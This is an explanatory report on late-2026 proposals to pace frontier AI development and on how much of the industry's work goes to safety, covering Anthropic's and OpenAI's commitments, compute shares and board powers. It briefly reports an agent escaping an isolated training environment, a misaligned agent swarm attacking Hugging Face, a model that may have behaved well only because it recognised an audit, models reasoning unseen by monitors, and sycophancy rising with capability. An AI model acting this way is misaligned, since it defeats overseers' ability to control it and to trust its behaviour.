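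The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer. This ban is necessary because, if algorithms kept improving 2.5-fold a year, developers could train a model as good as GPT-4 within the limit in a little over three years. A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large data centres, because research may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. The MIRI researchers thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

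The next calls came from inside the industry. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company urged the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. In July, employees of frontier companies signed a joint statement. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134, and a higher count of 1,386 probably includes people who signed later.

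The employees asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given country or worldwide. Under that definition, pacing could mean a delay of anywhere from days to decades.

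### What would anyone do with the time?

Anthropic's chief executive joined the call in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

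He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

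Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models give researchers plenty of real misbehaviour to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

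One reply is that the signatories of the 2023 letter had already proposed how to use the time. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety rules, with outside audits, and governments to build the capacity to regulate. None of that required a model that could deceive anyone. Companies began admitting embedded evaluators only in autumn 2026. One of the two main purposes of Anthropic's recent delay is to improve security, which the company could have worked on in 2023. Amodei's earlier work also weakens his position somewhat, because in 2016 he and his colleagues argued that researchers could learn about AI accidents from the much weaker systems of the day.

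Amodei's argument about experiments is stronger. A six-month pause in 2023 would not have given researchers more time with the models of 2026, unless it had somehow prolonged the later stages too. But this shows only that the best time to study alignment had not yet come. Three years of preparation might still have helped governments and evaluators be more ready when the informative models arrived.

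### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits, which OpenAI calls "evolving", could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

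They suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model gives probability *p* to the fragment of text that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

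Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks that most AI methods use the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of text. Perplexity summarises that progress in a single number. It reaches a ceiling more slowly than ordinary tests do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although competitors can see from them where the company stands.

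Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's scores, but he opposed using loss alone as a limit. His main objection was that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while barely changing its loss. He illustrated this with OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
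|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually shows the least it will be able to do, but not the most. More recent data support this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, while measured capability has not accelerated as much.

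Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily evade the limit. Customers pay for what a finished model can do, so a company loses nothing by adjusting its training to make the raw model's loss look worse. Making the finished model look less capable, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage companies to do more in the second, where he sees more danger. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the reward in one of them can teach a model to misbehave.

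凤凰网 reports some evidence for this last point. Anthropic scored four recent models for misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2, which suggests that alignment training works better on a stronger foundation. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may just have behaved well for the audit. Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. He hopes the models that monitor them will improve at the same rate.

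Kaplan wants developers to track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, instead of relying on a single limit. He would keep loss as an early warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that loss leaves out at least half of what matters and is hard to compare between companies, which use different data and ways of dividing up text. He still thinks every company should publish its scores, because the trend within a single family of models is informative.

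Choosing what to measure is the easier half of the problem. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concluded that the proposal amounted to having no limits. That is too harsh if other companies and governments fill in the details, but for now OpenAI could build a model of any ability without violating the proposal.

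### What the companies actually did

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. It says it also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment, and that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

In his second essay, on 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would postpone the training further if it needed to. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American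 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of initial training and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work, and a third thought that a staff member would probably reveal it if the pause were fake.

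Four days later, Kaplan published figures showing that Anthropic already had an unreleased model from November that scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it sells. Anthropic was using the stronger model internally. The delay may still have hurt Anthropic, but the company had plenty to work on while it waited.

The same figures show no sign of a slowdown during the autumn. Scores for the three internal Claude models that Kaplan lists rose 10.5 points in about three months, from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November. The same gain took eight months between Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 in February 2025.

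Anthropic's other measure is a waiting period. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic has for years used AI for ordinary development work, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei distinguishes this from full recursive self-improvement without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be reckless for any company.

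As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for capability work. The company can still use the model for safety research during those two weeks. Giving protective work this head start puts a small part of Bostrom's differential technological development into practice.

By the end of 2026, the delayed training run had reached the third grade of uptake because Anthropic was carrying it out. The waiting period was still only a promise, made days earlier, and Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier enough to trigger it.

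### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much each measure would delay more capable AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the project's computer model of AI progress to estimate the delay to two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

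| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Anthropic's six-week delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The delay holds up one training run while research continues, so by January Anthropic should have better methods for that run.

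A waiting period gains more time, but not a great deal. Suppose a new model would let a company do research 20 per cent faster than the previous one. If the company waits 14 days before using it, it does 14 days' worth of research at the old speed instead of 16.8. The new model can then make up the missing 2.8 days' worth in 2.3 days, which is the length of the delay. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait causes a delay of seven days. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is accelerating research most, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delays also add up over successive models.

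Lifland's estimates for the longer period rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. The estimates for the 14-day rule assume that Anthropic follows it throughout the period of rapid progress, when breaking it would be most tempting. All the estimates are medians of very wide ranges and depend on a model of how AI research will speed up that nobody has been able to test, so they are useful mainly for comparing one measure with another.

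On that comparison, none of Anthropic's measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk, but a cap on research might. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an auditor check, and use no more than 15 per cent of it to make AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it began in January 2027. They doubt that a year would be enough, and would use it to negotiate something longer-lasting. The cap would be hard to verify, since auditors would have to decide whether an experiment on, say, monitoring also makes models more capable.

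### Who decides, and who benefits?

The political scientist David Karpf objects to pacing because of who decides. A decision about how fast AI should advance affects everyone, but so far a few executives have proposed the limits, chosen the measures and judged their own compliance. Amodei and Altman agree that society must have a say, but neither explains how. Lifland wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases. He expects people to dispute its judgments because the science of assessing these risks is poor, but he prefers those judgments to a company's assessment of its own work.

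In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into writing rules that would burden its competitors. Slowing the whole field would suit a company that was ahead. The timing of Anthropic's statements has also drawn comment. According to Fudan University's article, its June appeal came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, and Amodei's second essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

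Parts of Amodei's programme are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress and that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulators would more likely want a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. Lowering the legal threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, though it would also cover smaller rivals. Sacks's accusation is a good reason to check whom each rule favours, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake, since a policy can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer.

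### Losing to China, or stopping altogether

Many opponents of a slowdown fear that China would take the lead. Amodei, who shares some of that fear, calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a four-month delay. If only American companies adopted it, that delay would use up a third to two-thirds of the lead. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on exports of AI chips. The lead might also shrink more slowly than this calculation suggests if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models.

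Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate, perhaps for an agreement like MIRI's draft. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

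Others want companies to stop without waiting for a deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible choice is to stop. He calculates that a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude would gain only 84 days, even if there were six more generations before the point of no return and no progress during the waits. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Supporters of this position call it "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

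The main argument against stopping is that the remaining companies might be worse. A reader who commented on Anthropic's delay gave an example in which AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60 per cent if somebody else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. But it might also persuade others to stop. If a worldwide halt raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, stopping would be the better choice if it had more than about a 57 per cent chance of leading to that halt. Someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous, or that Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, would think stopping worthwhile at a much lower chance of a worldwide halt.

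## How much of the industry's work goes to safety?

Slowing AI development gains time, but the time only helps if people use it to learn how to make AI safe. Bostrom recommended doing both, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. The industry does far more safety research than in 2014, when two small institutes did almost all of it, but that growth alone does not meet Bostrom's standard, which depends on whether the protective technologies arrive first.

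Suppose a company does 6 units of safety work and 94 units of capability work, and doubles both every year. After three years it does eight times as much of each, so safety is still 6% of the total. For safety to catch up, people's knowledge of how to control AI has to grow faster than AI's abilities. Even that may not be enough if safety starts far behind, because people need to know how to control each level of capability by the time somebody builds it.

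Alignment research provides only part of the protection needed. Nielsen notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that even an obedient superintelligence could serve a doomsday cult, so protective technology would also include things like vaccines and secure software.

A company that wants to do more safety research can take the computing power from its customers or from its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options in an economic model. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers longer to work before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better AI, and the model limits how much service they can lose. If development at full speed had a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early on would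 cut that to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how much safety a given amount of computing power buys, which nobody has measured.

### What people count

There are many measures of AI capability. For example, The Decoder reports that Anthropic estimates the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone is doubling about every four months. Safety knowledge has no comparable measure, so people usually measure the effort that goes into it.

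DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a widely quoted Georgetown University figure that about 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 dealt with safety, broadly defined to include ethics. At three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, by a count in which a language model read each title and abstract. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with Chinese authors, though China's output grew much faster.

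The leading companies now publish less about how they build their models. If they keep capability research secret but publish safety research, safety's share of papers rises even when its share of the work does not. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which counts publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that its count may have little to do with what readers really want to know.

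Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical problems. The total had grown by roughly 40 per cent a year from about 400 in 2022. Such counts depend on guesses about the large companies. They leave out people who work on safety only part of the time, as well as AI agents, which can now run some safety experiments from start to finish, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

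EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* attributes to Stuart Russell a 10,000 to 1 ratio of investment in capability to investment in safety. That matches the page's comparison of more than $100 billion in company spending with about $10 million in public funding for safety research, which leaves out what companies and donors spend on safety. The same page lists $100 million for the UK's AI safety institute alone, which would lower the ratio to roughly 1,000 to 1. EA Crux Project estimates that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna have given about $336 million to AI safety.

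**Computing power.** The most informative figure is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate covers only one company and one week. Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share does not show its total effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026, a Chinese news report). The company published its methods so that other companies could produce comparable figures (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

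A small share is cheap to increase. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>.

If safety research followed the same formula, doubling its share of computing power from 6 to 12 per cent would speed it up by about 37 per cent with the same staff. The share for all other work would fall from 94 to 88 per cent, which would slow that work by only about 3 per cent. If safety research depends less on computing power, as Anthropic suggests, the gain would be smaller, for example about 15 per cent with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.45.

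The share also depends heavily on what counts as safety. OpenAI said in August 2026 that monitoring its models added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A hypothetical company might use 100 units of computing power for research and development, including 6 for safety research. If half of the other 94 units go to running models that need this kind of monitoring, the monitoring adds 9.4 units. Counting it as safety raises the share from 6 to 14 per cent, although the company does no additional safety research. Monitoring makes the company safer today, but it may teach researchers little about controlling a much stronger model.

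### OpenAI's 20 per cent promise

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve a share of computing power for safety. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work over four years.

The words "to date" limited OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, so the promised share would shrink as its total grew. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, the promised amount would be about 6 per cent of the total after one year and less than 2 per cent after two.

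The team did publish influential experiments in December 2023 on training a strong model with a weaker model's judgments. Anthropic later gave the same problem to its own AI agents. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

But half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it got far less computing power than promised. OpenAI reassessed the team's computing budget every quarter. Leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to reports that Quartz summarised. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth.

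A later *New Yorker* investigation found that the team received 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That fits the last reading best, but OpenAI closed the team within its first year. Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

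Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November, and Goldman (2024) notes that he seemed to disappear after Altman returned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar research. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, joined him there in August. Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that OpenAI had lost nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AGI.

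In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it was still keeping its promise, and Altman described the 20 per cent as covering safety efforts across the whole company. His description is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the computing power in the same sentence. The wider definition also makes the promise much easier to keep, because it can include work that OpenAI needs to do anyway, such as stopping customers from misusing its products.

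No single team replaced Superalignment. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee later that May, and alignment research continued under other managers. The company created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. OpenAI's goal also changed, from building an automated alignment researcher to building a general AI researcher that could also work on alignment.

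The pledge counts as written policy, the second grade of uptake. OpenAI did some of the research, but on the available evidence it did not keep the pledge once other teams wanted the same chips.

### Can safety teams delay a launch?

Under the published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, safety staff generally supply the evidence and more senior people make the decision. A safety team's influence therefore depends largely on whether executives listen to it.

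The main research teams Anthropic lists include alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and a Frontier Red Team that studies dangerous capabilities. Under its scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have had the final say. Kaplan, the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so he helped lead the company's research and also helped judge whether the results were safe.

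Google DeepMind has alignment researchers, and councils of senior staff review the company's work. Shane Legg leads the council on AGI safety. Under the company's framework, such councils consider how to respond when a model reaches a warning level, but the framework does not give researchers a veto.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. In its 2025 framework, Meta said that it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk, and that senior leaders would make that judgment. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of privacy and social risks from product changes.

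xAI's safety team appears to have been the weakest of the four. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of an already small team had left in the weeks before people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. xAI has a written risk policy, but a policy is of little use without people to apply it.

Even a respected safety team can have too little time before a launch. OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024, the same month it closed its Superalignment team, according to *The Washington Post*.

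Many safety researchers chose to work inside companies despite these limits. *Have we already lost?* (2026) recalls a 2024 plan that included investing heavily in Anthropic to have a place to do research and gain a "seat at the table". The writer now thinks that the AI safety community went "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence. If so, the companies' safety staff may have grown partly by hiring people who could otherwise have judged the companies from outside.

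### Is it safety research or capability research?

Training from human preferences began partly as safety research, and it also turned language models into successful products. A company could honestly count this work as safety research or as product development. More capable models also make fewer careless mistakes, so a company might present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

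In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how common this problem was. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models, to give each model a single capability score. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test.

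A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. A high score always means safer behaviour.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
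| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A developer could improve its safety score on the first four tests just by building a more capable model, but more capable models did worse on the last two. They knew more about ethics but were more likely to flatter people. The result can also depend on the formula used. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found a correlation with accuracy of 95.5 per cent for one and 20.1 per cent for the other.

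A high correlation between models' scores on a safety test and their general capabilities cannot show that research on the test is worthless. The developers of the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability alone did nothing for safety. A low correlation does not show that a test is good, since a useless test would probably also have a low correlation.

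The models in the study are now old, but later results also suggest that models can become more capable without becoming safer. In 2025 Ren and others introduced MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Results for 2026 models are mixed. Anthropic's largest model misbehaved least in the company's audits, while OpenAI's Astra behaved better than its predecessor in some tests and worse than earlier models in others.

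Some researchers reply that safety methods *should* improve products. People want an assistant that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, and companies are more likely to adopt methods that help them sell one. This is a good argument for using such methods, but a weaker one for counting them towards a safety pledge, because companies already have a commercial reason to develop them. A pledge adds most when it pays for work that companies would otherwise neglect. Gan's model is another reason for care over what counts. In the model, committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capability.

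In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) doubt that anyone can draw a perfect boundary between capability and safety research. They would count ambiguous work as capability research, because they think wrongly restricting some safety work does less harm than letting companies relabel capability work as safety. They would also largely ignore work that uses little computing power. If these rules proved too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work.

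### What companies promised in late 2026

Anthropic's promises were the most relevant to safety research. Besides delaying a training run and giving safety researchers a 14-day head start with new models, it said outside evaluators would monitor measures such as its split of computing power (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). In October it also pledged at least 5 per cent of its shares to a public-benefit fund, according to *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026). The shares could be worth a great deal, but public benefit is much broader than safety research.

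Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million worth of computing power over five years (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). That averages $50 million a year, which could pay for more than 2,700 experiments like Anthropic's with nine automated researchers, which cost about $18,000. Recipients will be able to say whether the computing power arrives, but its stated value depends on the price Nvidia sets.

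None of these promises sets a minimum share for safety. ptd (2026) argues in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies should commit to using 25 per cent of their compute for safety once a model scores 205 on Epoch's capability index. The figure comes partly from nuclear plants, where safety can account for 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs, and ptd says 25 per cent is obviously not enough. If Anthropic's internal models kept improving at the autumn's pace, they would pass 205 on the company's own version of the index in spring 2027.

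Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor would have to check that the company uses its known computers as it claims and that it has no hidden ones. Larsen and Dean give an invented example of what a company might disclose, in which 64 per cent of computing power goes to capability research, 4 per cent to other research and 4 per cent to safeguards that screen for misuse. Separate figures like these would let outsiders apply their own definition of safety.

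Auditors would still need to know whether the "other research" was about safety. The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding that judgment by requiring companies to publish all the code and results from their minimum safety allocation, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to label capability research as safety research, since its competitors could read it. But safety results can also help competitors build stronger models, as MIRI feared when it stopped publishing by default, so some of the most valuable work might need to be exempt.

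## Who was given the power to stop an unsafe project?

An auditor can report that a company neglects safety, but somebody else has to make the company change. Several early writers wanted an outside body to have that power. Companies have since given part of it to nonprofit boards and trusts, and governments have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. These arrangements mostly concern the release of finished models, and very few clearly let anyone outside management stop a model's training.

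### Review boards and regulators

Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AGI research without careful safety design in advance was unethical. They proposed university-style review boards that would read each AI research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI, such as a spellchecker, or might lead to AGI. Only work that might lead to AGI would face restrictions.

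There was some reason to think scientists would cooperate. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up rules for experiments that move DNA between species, and prohibited a few, such as cloning pathogens. Researchers largely kept to the rules, even though breaking them could have given a laboratory an advantage over its rivals.

But the plan depended on recognising AGI research before it began, and Goertzel and Pitt had already objected that nobody could say where narrow AI ended. A board reviewing OpenAI's plans for its language model GPT-2 would have seen a program for predicting the next word, with little to distinguish it from narrow AI, yet a larger version of the same approach led to today's agents. University boards also have little authority over private companies, where most of this work now happens. The idea still survived in academic circles. The Future of Privacy Forum's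 *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) cites Yampolskiy and Fox among many earlier calls for such boards, and proposes one based on the committees that oversee biological safety.

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wanted a government regulator. He was then president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called on every government to regulate its development, and on the United States to create a new agency to do so.

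Companies would periodically show this agency what their systems could do, though not how they worked. Beyond a certain checkpoint, the agency might require them to use only computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these measures would prevent anything except accidents, because people would always be the weakest part of the plan. He did not think a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead. He thanked several people for reading his drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

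Altman repeated the request in May 2023, when he was running a company it would apply to. As OpenAI's chief executive, he told a US Senate committee that an agency should license the most powerful models and be able to revoke a licence. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A licensing agency therefore had his public support, the first grade of uptake, only while nobody was close to creating one.

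### OpenAI's board and the five days in November

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) promised that the nonprofit's board would stay in control and that the mission would come before investors' returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The paperwork that investors and employees signed opened with a warning that the mission came before returns.

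OpenAI's board had the formal power to stop any project, since it controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

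The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 for the company, concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The board hadn't ordered anyone to halt a training run, though people often describe the firing as a safety board's failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. The episode still shows what would happen to a board that tried to stop a project. The board's authority depended on employees who could take their skills elsewhere, and on Microsoft, which supplied the computing power and was ready to hire them. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

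The directors weakened their position by giving the staff almost no evidence for their accusation. A board that published a frightening test result might keep more of its employees' support, but it would still need most of them to accept a large financial loss.

### What the nonprofit controls now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The change needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI gave up on ending the nonprofit's control, and its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's directors.

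Under the conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow a release.

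These are real legal powers, but they are narrower than the old ones. Not For Private Gain finds that the mission used to come before profit in every decision, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit has lost its control of the business, apart from those decisions and the choice of directors.

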